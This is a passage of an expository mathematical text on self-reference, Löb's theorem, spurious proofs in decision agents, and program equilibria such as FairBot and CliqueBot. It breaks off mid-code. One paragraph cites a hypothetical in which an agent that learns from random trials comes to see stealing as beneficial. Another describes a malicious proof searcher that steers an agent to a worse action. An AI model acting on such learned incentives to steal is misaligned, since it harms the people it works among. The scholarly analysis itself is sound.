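Gödel constructed this one sentence in 1931 but didn't state a general lemma. Most authors credit the lemma to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who published *The Logical Syntax of Language* in 1934. Smith (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, objects that Carnap proved a slightly weaker result, that for every F there is a G for which the equivalence is *true*. In the lemma, the theory also proves the equivalence. According to Smith, Gödel credited Carnap with the weaker result in his 1934 Princeton lectures.

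Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, leaves out Carnap and credits J. Barkley Rosser with the first explicit statement of the lemma, in 1939, a year after Kleene published his theorem. The exact counterpart of Kleene's theorem, in which G may have a free variable, did not appear until a 1962 paper by Richard Montague. Smorynski also found that many standard textbooks, including Kleene's, omitted the lemma.

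Salehi (2020), in *On the Diagonal Lemma of Gödel and Carnap*, finds essentially one proof of the lemma in the literature since 1934. Sam Buss, quoted in the blog post *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic*, calls the proof "quite simple but rather tricky and difficult to conceptualize".

### An agent written as a sentence

Suppose an agent takes a box if and only if the theory proves that it does. If A is the sentence "the agent takes the box", the agent's rule is

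A ↔ □A

The lemma gives us such a sentence:

1. Let Proof(p, x) be a formula for "p is the code number of a proof of sentence number x". Checking a proof is mechanical, since each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines, so Q can represent the check.
2. Let Prov(x) be ∃p Proof(p, x). Then □A is short for Prov(⌜A⌝).
3. Apply the lemma with Prov as F. That is, let B(x) be ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ Prov(y)), let k be its code number, and let A be B(k).

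Written out, this A states that the theory proves a certain sentence, namely the one we get by putting k into formula number k. It mentions no agent and no box. To connect it with an agent program, we can let "takes the box" mean "outputs 1" and give `build` this task, along with a proof checker called `proves`:

```python
def main():
    claim = "the program " + repr(text) + " outputs 1"
    p = 0
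    while not proves(p, claim): p = p + 1
    return 1
```

If a is the resulting program, the sentence Out(a, 1) is true if and only if the theory proves it. If there is no proof, the search never ends, so this agent can leave the box only by never acting.

At first, the equation seems to permit either action. The agent might take the box because there is a proof, or leave it because there is none. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Löb's theorem, which comes later, answers this question.

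Two agents can also have rules that refer to each other. Heck's *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* mentions a version of the lemma for several formulas at once, the counterpart of the double recursion theorem. This version gives sentences A and C with A ↔ □C and C ↔ □A, so that each agent takes its box if and only if the theory proves that the other does.

### Does the sentence really refer to itself?

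Logicians often describe Gödel's G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable. One objection is that the lemma proves only an equivalence, which is not enough to show that G refers to itself. Picollo, in *Reference in Arithmetic*, points out that every sentence P is equivalent to "P, and ⌜P⌝ = ⌜P⌝", which mentions P. Similarly, `0=0` satisfies the box-taking agent's equation, because the theory proves both `0=0` and that `0=0` is provable, and therefore proves the two equivalent. But `0=0` does not mention provability.

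Gödel seems to have had some sympathy with this. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, quotes a footnote in which Gödel wrote that his sentence only asserts that a certain formula is unprovable, and that it turns out "only subsequently (and so to speak by chance)" that this formula is the sentence itself. Heck makes the related point that G picks itself out by a description, as "the only sentence in italics on page 5 is not true" might if it were printed in italics on page 5. The sentence F(⌜G⌝) does use G's number as a name, but it is a different sentence from G.

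A deflationary reply, given in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023), is that "says of itself" just means, in modern logic, that the equivalence is a theorem of the background theory. Smullyan, in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, also uses the phrase only "in a purely extensional sense", and Picollo agrees that Gödel's and Löb's theorems need nothing more. But on this reading `0=0` says of itself that it is provable, and it is surely not the kind of sentence Henkin was asking about.

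Another reply is to build a sentence that contains an expression for itself, as the 37-character line of Python does. If the language has a symbol for every function of a certain basic kind, it has a term t whose value is the code number of the sentence F(t). This matters for statements about a sentence's own grammar. Heck's example is a sentence that is true if and only if its right-hand side is false. The usual proof of the lemma instead produces a sentence that begins with ∃ and has no right-hand side.

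Kripke argues that direct self-reference is harmless. If we give the string of marks "Jack is short" the name Jack, the sentence is about itself. This is not circular, because we can name the marks before we interpret them. Kripke does the same in arithmetic by adding a new constant for each formula, with an axiom that sets the constant equal to the code number of that formula applied to the constant. The added constants and axioms yield no new theorems in the original language, and Gödel's theorem still follows.

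So arithmetic can have sentences that contain terms for themselves. But even this doesn't settle what such a sentence amounts to, as Georg Kreisel found in 1953. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, give a simplified version of Kreisel's example, due to Henkin:

1. Let t be a term whose value is the code number of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)".
2. Let Prov*(x) be the formula "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". The theory proves Prov*(⌜P⌝) for exactly the sentences P that it proves, since the only sentence the extra clause excludes is a plain contradiction.
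3. Prov*(t) is the sentence in step 1. So it contains a term for itself and ascribes Prov* to itself, and the theory refutes it.

If Prov is a standard formula for provability, the usual diagonal construction applied to Prov* gives a different sentence, which the theory proves. This sentence and the refutable one ascribe the same property to themselves. Grabmayr and colleagues call the refutable one accidental and propose conditions on the construction that exclude it. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, suggests that we should perhaps stay sceptical about whether arithmetic can fully represent self-reference.

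The dispute makes no difference for the box-taking agent, because Löb's theorem implies that every solution of A ↔ □A is provable, as long as □ obeys the standard laws of provability. It can matter a great deal for other properties. For example, a sentence that ascribes an even code number to itself may be true or false, depending on the coding and the construction.

### The same doubt about programs

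Programs have accidental solutions too. This one outputs the length of its own code:

```python
print(8)
```

It has eight characters, but it never computes its text and is correct only by luck. The earlier program that prints 75 constructs its text and measures it. Either will do if we only want a program that outputs its own length, but `build` gives us a method that works for every task.

The objection that the lemma gives only equivalence is weaker against Kleene's theorem, which gives a program its exact code. Rogers's theorem is closer to the lemma, since it guarantees only that a program and its transformed version behave the same way. Heck's point about descriptions also applies to quines, because a quine obtains its text by following a recipe rather than by referring to itself directly, though the text it obtains is still its own.

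Halbach borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He may learn every fact about Lingens without realising that he is Lingens. An agent program could likewise hold its own code among a thousand other programs and prove theorems about it, yet never use those theorems to choose its action. Neither Kleene's theorem nor the diagonal lemma specifies which text is the agent's own. The programmer of the Newcomb agent did that by writing a `decide` function that treats every run of `text` as the agent's own choice.

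## Agents that simulate themselves or prove things about themselves

An agent that has its own code can examine the code as text, run it to find out what it outputs, or search for proofs about its output.

Examining the text is harmless. Here is a task for `build`, where 1 means going left and 2 means going right:

```python
def main(): return 1 if len(text) % 2 == 0 else 2
```

The resulting agent goes left if its code has an even number of characters. The code has 142, so the agent outputs 1, for left. The code's length is fixed before the agent starts, so the action appears on only one side of its equation. The agent therefore halts as long as its test of the code halts.

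### Running one's own code

The next two tasks, with the interpreter `universal` pasted in above them, produce agents that run themselves. One copies the result, and the other swaps 1 and 2:

```python
def main(): return universal(text)

def main(): return 3 - universal(text)
```

Either action satisfies the copier's equation, A = A, and neither satisfies the opposer's, A = 3 − A. Yet both agents run forever, like the similar agents in the best-reply games, and counting their steps shows that they do so for the same reason.

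Suppose one of these agents halts after n steps. Before it can answer, it has to finish simulating a run of its own code, which also takes n steps. An interpreter takes at least one step for each step it simulates, so the simulation takes at least n steps, and returning the answer takes at least one more. Then n would be at least n + 1, which is impossible, so the agent never halts, regardless of what it would have done with the result.

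A time limit makes the agent halt but doesn't help it learn anything. Suppose the agent simulates itself for at most a million steps, and outputs 1 if the simulation hasn't finished by then. The simulation can never finish in time, because the agent would then take more steps than the run it simulates, although both run the same code. So the agent always outputs 1.

The count assumes the agent follows the whole run, but a proof can skip most of it. A loop that counts to a trillion and then returns 1 takes over a trillion steps to run, while a proof that it returns 1 takes only a few lines. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper that explains the theorem through Python quines, makes a similar contrast. It turns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" into a program that loops forever because it has to evaluate its own text. When "provable" replaces "true", the program halts because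 it only has to describe the proofs of a text.

### Löb's theorem

For any sentence P, the sentence □P → P states that if the theory proves P, then P is true. We might expect a theory with only true theorems to prove this for every P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it can do so only for the sentences that it proves anyway. *Löb's theorem*, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state for every formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, is:

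If the theory proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three laws of provability:

- If the theory proves P, it proves □P.
- The theory proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- The theory proves □P → □□P.

The first law holds because a theory that can check proofs can confirm any particular proof. The second holds because joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q. The third is that the theory can prove the first law. Now suppose the theory proves □P → P.

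1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ (□L → P). In effect, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. So the theory proves L → (□L → P). By the first two laws, it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third law, □L → □□L. So the theory proves □L → □P.
4. Since □P → P by assumption, the theory proves □L → P.
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to L. So the theory proves L, and by the first law it proves □L.
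6. From steps 4 and 5, it proves P.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If A ↔ □A is provable, then so is □A → A, and by the theorem A is provable. The agent that searches without limit for a proof that it takes the box therefore finds one and takes the box.

If P is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the theory is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

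The argument works for any operator that obeys the three laws in a language with self-referring sentences, even if □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Logics of knowledge usually add □P → P for every P, meaning that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's argument then yields every P. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they allow self-referring sentences, and that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

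### A program that predicts its own output

A real program can't search forever and still be sure to act. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, asked what happens if the search has a limit:

```python
def main():
    if proves("this program returns 1", nmax): return 1
    if proves("this program returns 2", nmax): return 2
    if proves("this program returns 3", nmax): return 3
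    return 0
```

The function `proves` checks every proof up to length `nmax`. The full program replaces the words "this program" with a quotation of its own text. All four outputs seem possible at first, since the program would make the conclusion of any proof it found true, and would return 0 if it found none.

Slepnev showed that the program returns 1 if `nmax` is large enough. The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses six length limits, n₁ to n₆, which grow quickly and are all smaller than `nmax`. For each i from 1 to 6, let □ᵢP mean that P has a proof of length at most nᵢ. Let A be the sentence "this program returns 1".

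1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L with L ↔ (□₁L → A).
2. From the program's code, □₆A → A. A proof of A within n₆ is also within `nmax`, and the program looks for proofs of A before anything else.
3. If L has a proof within n₁, we can extend it with step 1 to a proof of □₁L → A within n₃.
4. So if □₁L itself has a proof within n₄, then A has one within n₅.
5. If L has a proof within n₁, then a somewhat longer proof, within n₂, confirms that it does. Since n₂ is smaller than n₄, step 4 applies, and □₁L → □₅A.
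6. Since n₅ is smaller than n₆, step 2 gives □₁L → A.
7. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
8. If n₁ is at least as long as the proof we have just given, then □₁L.
9. From steps 6 and 8, A.

Step 8 requires n₁ to exceed the length of a proof that mentions n₁. This can be done without circularity because the proof only has to contain the digits of n₁, and even a billion has only ten digits. So n₁ can grow much faster than the length of the proof.

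The argument depends on the order of the program's tests. If we swap the first two lines of the body, the same reasoning shows that the program returns 2. If `nmax` is too small for any of the three proofs, the program returns 0.

Slepnev's program and the copier both do whatever they determine they will do. The copier must finish simulating its own run before it can return an answer, so it never returns one. Slepnev's program only needs to find a proof of what it will do, and that proof can be much shorter than the search that finds it.

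### Three equations and their solutions

*Provability logic* studies equations like A ↔ □A without the details of arithmetic. Its formulas are built from letters, the usual logical symbols and □, and its axioms are the laws above and Löb's theorem. A formula is *modalized* in the letter p if every occurrence of p is inside the scope of a □.

The *modal fixed-point theorem* states that every equation p ↔ F(p) in which F is modalized in p has a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. A solution is a formula H, without the letter p, such that the logic proves H ↔ F(H). Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits the theorem to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who found it independently. Van Benthem also credits Claudio Bernardi, and notes that a mechanical procedure finds H.

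Barasz and colleagues carry uniqueness over to arithmetic. If two sentences satisfy the same modalized equation, Peano arithmetic proves them equivalent, however differently someone constructed them. So we can work out what an agent does from its equation alone. In these three examples, A is "the agent takes the box":

```
equation      solution    the agent          does the theory prove it?
A ↔ □A        ⊤           takes the box      yes
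A ↔ ¬□A       ¬□⊥         takes the box      no
A ↔ □¬A       □⊥          leaves the box     no
```

The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. The last two columns assume that all of the theory's theorems are true.

Löb's theorem has already given us the first solution.

The agent with A ↔ ¬□A takes the box unless the theory proves that it will. This is Gödel's sentence, and we can solve the equation in both directions:

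1. A contradiction implies everything, so □⊥ → □A. Hence ¬□A → ¬□⊥, which means A → ¬□⊥.
2. If □A, then □□A by the third law. The equation also turns □A into □¬□A. So the theory proves both □A and its negation, and □⊥.
3. Therefore ¬□⊥ → ¬□A, and ¬□A is equivalent to A.

So the agent takes the box if and only if the theory is consistent. The agent does take the box, but the theory can't prove this, because it can't prove its own consistency. A program that searches only for proofs up to some length, and takes the box if it finds none, does the same. The theory can prove what this program does by following its run, but that proof is too long for the program to find.

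The agent with A ↔ □¬A takes the box if and only if the theory proves that it won't. Let B be ¬A. Then B ↔ ¬□B, which is the previous equation, so B is equivalent to ¬□⊥ and A to □⊥. The agent would therefore take the box only if the theory were inconsistent. If the theory is consistent, the agent leaves the box, but the theory never proves that it does.

The restriction to modalized formulas is needed because equations without boxes can have many solutions or none. Every sentence solves A ↔ A, as with the copier, and no sentence solves A ↔ ¬A, as with the opposer.

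### Slepnev's agent of 2010

The agents so far prove things about their actions but don't care about payoffs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev described one that does. It searches for proofs, up to some length, of statements of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U". Then it takes the largest U it has found and returns the corresponding A:

```python
def agent():
    found = theorems(limit)
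    return max(found, key=lambda pair: pair[1])[0]
```

Here `theorems` returns every pair (A, U) for which it has found a proof. In the Newcomb world program, the agent easily proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1. Neither proof uses the agent's own code.

"Implies" here means logical implication, which is true whenever its first part is false. Since the agent returns 1, returning 2 implies a payoff of $1,000, and it also implies a payoff of $7,000,000. If the agent had found a proof of the $7,000,000 claim, that would have been the largest payoff on its list, so it would have returned 2 and earned $1,000, making the proved claim false. So if the theory is sound, the agent finds no such proof before it acts. The claim can still be proved in the theory by tracing the agent's whole search and showing that it returns 1, but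 this proof is longer than the limit.

Slepnev concluded that an agent with complete knowledge of itself and its world can still compare actions it won't take. He put nearly every verb in his description of this process, from "imagines" to "chooses", in scare quotes.

Relying on true statements would not be enough for the agent. A commenter on the post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an adviser who is confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 a payoff of 5. An agent that follows this advice takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

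### Taking $5 instead of $10

The 2010 agent needs a limit on the length of proofs, and Slepnev later objected that nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be. An agent that instead stops as soon as it has proved one payoff for each action can go wrong even in a very simple world, where it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and the payoff is the bill it takes.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example. Their agent takes the $10 by default, and takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 is better:

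```python
def world(): return agent()

def agent():
    for x, y in ((5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5)):
        claim = f"(A = 5 → U = {x}) and (A = 10 → U = {y})"
        if proves(claim, limit): return 5
    return 10
```

In the claims, A is the agent's output and U is the world's. It seems that the agent should never find such a proof. But if the limit is large enough, it always does. Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The theory can reason as follows:

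1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof of P, or of another claim on its list, and returns 5.
2. So A = 5, and the world returns 5. This makes the first half of P true.
3. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false, so it implies anything, including U = 0. This makes the second half of P true.
4. Therefore □P → P.

By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P. (If proof length is limited, this requires the bounded version of the theorem.) The agent finds the proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Searching through longer proofs makes the agent do worse, because with a short enough limit it finds no proof and takes the $10.

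They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent looks only for proofs in favour of the $5. An agent that accepts a proof in favour of either bill and starts with the shortest proofs will take the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill yields its own value. But if we rewrite the world to pay the same amounts after a complicated calculation, the agent may find the spurious proof first, because only the natural proof has to include the calculation.

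Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* (2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate searcher. The agent checks each proof and acts on any valid proof that some action is best, but the searcher looks only for a proof that the $5 is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the searcher can make the agent take the $5 by giving it a valid proof. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and added that such a searcher could arise by accident if a programmer made the search begin with whichever actions seemed likely to have short proofs.

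*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses the existence of a proof with the agent finding it. This is a fair criticism of careless versions of the argument. The difference doesn't matter in the example above, because any proof that the agent can act on leads to the $5. If an agent could also find a proof in favour of the $10, the argument would need an extra assumption about which proof the agent finds first.

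Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how the order in which an agent searches affects its choice of action. The paper's agents have an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether the theory proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

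Suppose the agent tries a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill, and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill. If the theory proved A ≠ 10, it would also prove A = 10 → U = 0. The agent would then record 5 and 0 and take the $5, which would make A ≠ 10 true. So by Löb's theorem, the theory does prove A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5.

Now suppose the agent tries a payoff of 10 first for both bills. If the theory proved A ≠ 10, the agent would record 10 for the $10 bill and take it, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore doesn't prove A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the actions pay.

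The failure comes from comparing actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a December 2013 workshop note, Fallenstein considers an agent that takes an action only after proving that it achieves a fixed goal, such as earning at least $7. This agent avoids the failure because it acts only on a proof of "if I take this action, I achieve the goal", and taking the action makes the "if" part true. But it may settle for much less than it could get. If we give it a fallback action and let it switch only to something provably better, the problem returns, because it must again prove what an action it doesn't take would yield. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works this way, with taking the $10 as its fallback.

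### Doing what one has proved one won't do

A spurious proof works by way of the fact that the agent won't take some action. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that keeps the agent from proving such facts: "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built it into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that would have seemed best in advance.) The agent uses an oracle for provability and goes through three steps:

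1. If the theory proves A ≠ a for some action a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that the theory proves A = a → U = u.
3. Do the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose this agent is offered the two bills and the theory proves A = 10 → U = 0. The theory also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world's code, so it proves A ≠ 10. Step 1 then makes the agent take the $10, which makes A ≠ 10 false. So if the theory is sound, there is no such spurious proof, and the agent finds only the payoffs 5 and 10 and takes the $10. The same argument shows that it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

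The agent never carries out the threat in step 1. The equation A ↔ □¬A describes a similar threat, and its solution is an agent that never takes the box. In both cases, the rule affects only what the theory can prove.

Nisan Stiennon (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote such an agent as a formula, so that it needs no oracle. The agent chooses C or D, and PA is Peano arithmetic:

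```
A = D   if PA proves A = C
A = C   otherwise, if PA proves A = D
A = C   otherwise, if for some a > b, PA proves that
        (A = C → payoff a) and (A = D → payoff b)
A = D   otherwise
```

The definition has A on both sides, and the diagonal lemma turns it into an ordinary formula. The agent's choice is not computable in general, because no program can always determine whether PA lacks a proof.

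Stiennon's main result concerns worlds that pay a for C and b for D. The agent chooses C if and only if a is greater than b. The result assumes that PA remains consistent when we add the axiom that PA is consistent. This is slightly more than the consistency of PA, and we can see why from the first two lines of the definition:

1. If PA proved A = C, the agent would choose D. PA can check this, so it would also prove A = D and be inconsistent.
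2. If PA proved A = D, PA could work out that the second line makes the agent choose C unless the first line applies. Since it also proves A = D, it would conclude that the first line applies, and hence, by the reasoning in step 1, that PA is inconsistent. So the enlarged theory would be inconsistent.

With both excluded, the agent reaches the third line. Spurious payoffs are impossible for the same reason as before. If a spurious proof made the third line apply, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one of the actions.

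Stiennon also proved that the agent chooses C in a prisoner's dilemma against itself, where each player gets 1 if both choose C and 0 if both choose D. The original proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev suggested that the theorem shouldn't be necessary, and Stiennon later found a proof without it. Because the agent's definition treats C and D differently, Stiennon also checked the game with the labels swapped. That case took longer, but the agent again chooses the action that is better for both players.

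### The rule without an oracle

An agent on a real computer has neither an oracle nor unlimited time. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) starts from the proof that no halting test exists, in which a program gets a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Nesov suggests that an agent can use the same step to make itself unpredictable to others or to itself. Simulating its whole decision to look for predictions would be too hard, but the agent only has to avoid predicting its action until it acts.

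Suppose the natural proofs about the payoffs have length at most L, and the agent examines proofs in order of length. It will then have all the proofs it needs after some number N of steps. Nesov's agent first runs its proof search for M > N steps and contradicts any prediction of its action that it finds.

To see why this works in Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent could prove within N steps that action 1 implies a payoff of 0. It can also prove that action 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000. Together, these proofs show that the agent won't take action 1, and the combined proof is only slightly longer than 2L. If M is large enough to cover proofs of that length, the agent finds the combined proof in its first search and responds by taking action 1. This makes the proven statement false, which is impossible if the theory is sound. So there is no such spurious proof within N steps, and the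 agent takes only the closed box.

The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter pointed out that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen in general, but it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs don't involve examining the agent's code.

The rule blocks only unconditional predictions. The agent can't prove which action it will take, but it can prove what follows from each action, including how a copy of itself would act. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of one's own actions.

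### What remains unsolved

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule not wholly satisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The alternative of trying the highest payoffs first needs no explicit threat but works for the same reason.

The rule also doesn't explain what makes a proof about an action spurious. One commenter on Slepnev's post suggested ignoring an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first part. Slepnev replied that one could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. Slepnev's agent also breaks down if any action lacks a provable payoff, which often happens in games between players with different payoffs or different programs.

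Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain it won't take the $10, then taking it has probability zero, and calculating the expected payoff means dividing 0 by 0. Making the agent slightly uncertain gives it an answer, but the answer may be a bad one. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that almost always goes left believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster and keeps going left, whatever is actually on the right.

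A common remedy is to make the agent try every action at random now and then, so that it learns what each one leads to. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which studies agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, describes this as the counterpart of playing chicken. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing it by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take.

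But a random trial may not show what happens when an agent takes an action deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that learns from random trials applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only in a rare random trial, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing benefits it. But if it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer can see this in the code and won't hire it.

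## Predictors, copies and opponents that have the agent's code

Programs that can have an agent's code include the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a copy of the agent, an opponent in a game, and the interviewer who reads a job applicant's source code. The agent can also have their code.

### The world as a template

We can write a world as a template with gaps where the agent's code goes. Let w be the function that fills the gaps, so that w(e) is the complete world program containing the agent with code e. Filling gaps is text editing, so w is computable and always halts.

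Suppose we want an agent to do d(e, u), where e is its own code and u is the world's. For instance, d might search for proofs about the two texts. If we define f(e) = d(e, w(e)), Kleene's theorem gives a code z with

φ_z() = d(z, w(z))

One use of the theorem is enough, because z determines the world's code. The earlier Newcomb agent worked this way, with `rest.replace("AGENT", repr(text))` as w. The function w can also insert a rewritten copy of the agent or pass the agent's code to a predictor.

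An agent with w built in works for only one world, so to cover many worlds we can give the agent the code of w as an input instead. Its rule is φ_z(w) = d(z, φ_w(z)), and constructing it again takes one use of the theorem.

The agent now has the whole text of its world, but that text doesn't determine what would happen if the agent acted differently. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) separately assume a program W_A(a) that describes the result of action a. They require only that W_A(a) give the actual result when a is the agent's actual action. In Newcomb's problem, both of the interventions compared earlier meet this requirement, though they lead to opposite choices.

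### Two programs with each other's code

If a world contains two exact copies of an agent, w inserts z twice. If it contains two different agents that must each have the other's code, we can use the double recursion theorem, proved earlier. For any two computable rules f and g, it provides codes a and b with φ_a() = f(a, b) and φ_b() = g(a, b).

Most work on games between programs uses a simpler setup, in which each program gets the other's code as an input. By Kleene's theorem there is a p with φ_p(y) = f(p, y), and a q with φ_q(x) = g(x, q). When each runs on the other's code, p outputs f(p, q) and q outputs g(p, q). These are the same two equations, with p and q in place of a and b.

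We can also turn programs with inputs into programs without them. Let a = S(p, q) and b = S(q, p), where S is the substitution function. Then a outputs whatever p outputs on q, and b outputs whatever q outputs on p. Program p has its own code and receives q, so it can compute b.

The results can differ if a rule depends on the exact text. In the proof of the double recursion theorem, the program a contains the whole text of b, so a test for identical texts always fails. But the texts S(p, q) and S(q, p) are identical exactly when p and q are.

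A language can also give each program its own code directly. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes this for convenience and notes that quining would give the same results. Receiving code as input has the practical advantage that a program can face opponents its programmer has never heard of.

### CliqueBot

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

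Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 described a program that cooperates with itself anyway. It is now usually called CliqueBot. Given to `build`, this task produces it, with 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting:

```python
def main(x): return 1 if x == text else 2
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and each get 2. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the other program gets at most 1. So neither player can gain by changing programs, a situation Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*.

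But if we add a comment to one of the two CliqueBots, both defect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved opponents would help only with the programs on the list, and someone would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Here is a version with a limit on proof length:

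```python
def main(x):
    claim = "program " + repr(x) + " outputs 1 on input " + repr(text)
    return 1 if proves(claim, limit) else 2
```

FairBot's move is easy to work out against a program that always cooperates or always defects, as long as the limit isn't tiny. When two FairBots play each other, each one's move seems to depend on the other's being settled first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and everyone's first answer was wrong, including Critch's own.

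In fact both cooperate. Let A and C be the sentences "the first FairBot cooperates" and "the second FairBot cooperates". With no limit on proof length, the argument is short:

1. From the code, □C → A and □A → C.
2. If "A and C" is provable, then so are A and C separately.
3. So □(A and C) → (A and C).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and C" is provable, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, which implies that two FairBots also cooperate if their limits are large enough. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how large the limits must be as an open problem, and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest sufficient limit for two particular agents in a weak proof system.

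The argument doesn't depend on the two FairBots having the same source code, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, provided these share enough of the reasoning. If FairBot's proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof it may use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against the defector, because an inconsistent Peano arithmetic would prove that the defector cooperates, and FairBot would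 then cooperate too. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that reverses FairBot's rule, called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs with large enough limits both defect, although CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates whenever it finds no proof. The proof is the argument about two FairBots with cooperation and defection swapped.

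The match between FairBot and CUPOD, with equal limits, was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved it by a "transposition argument" and checked the proof in the proof language Lean. The idea is that exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other:

1. Suppose there is a proof within the limit that FairBot defects against CUPOD.
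2. Exchange the two words throughout. The result is a proof of the same length that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot.
3. FairBot finds this second proof and cooperates. But the first proof shows that it defects, which is impossible if the proof system is sound.
4. So neither proof exists within the limit. FairBot, lacking a proof of cooperation, defects. CUPOD, lacking a proof of defection, cooperates.

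FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. When each program plays against its own kind, FairBot also does well and CUPOD also does badly.

### Running the opponent

Proving things about a large neural network may be hopeless, but running it is easy. The earlier agent that copies its opponent does this, and its one serious defect is that it never halts against itself. Oesterheld's remedy is to make it cooperate at once with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, and `universal` and `random` available, the task for `build` is:

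```python
def main(x):
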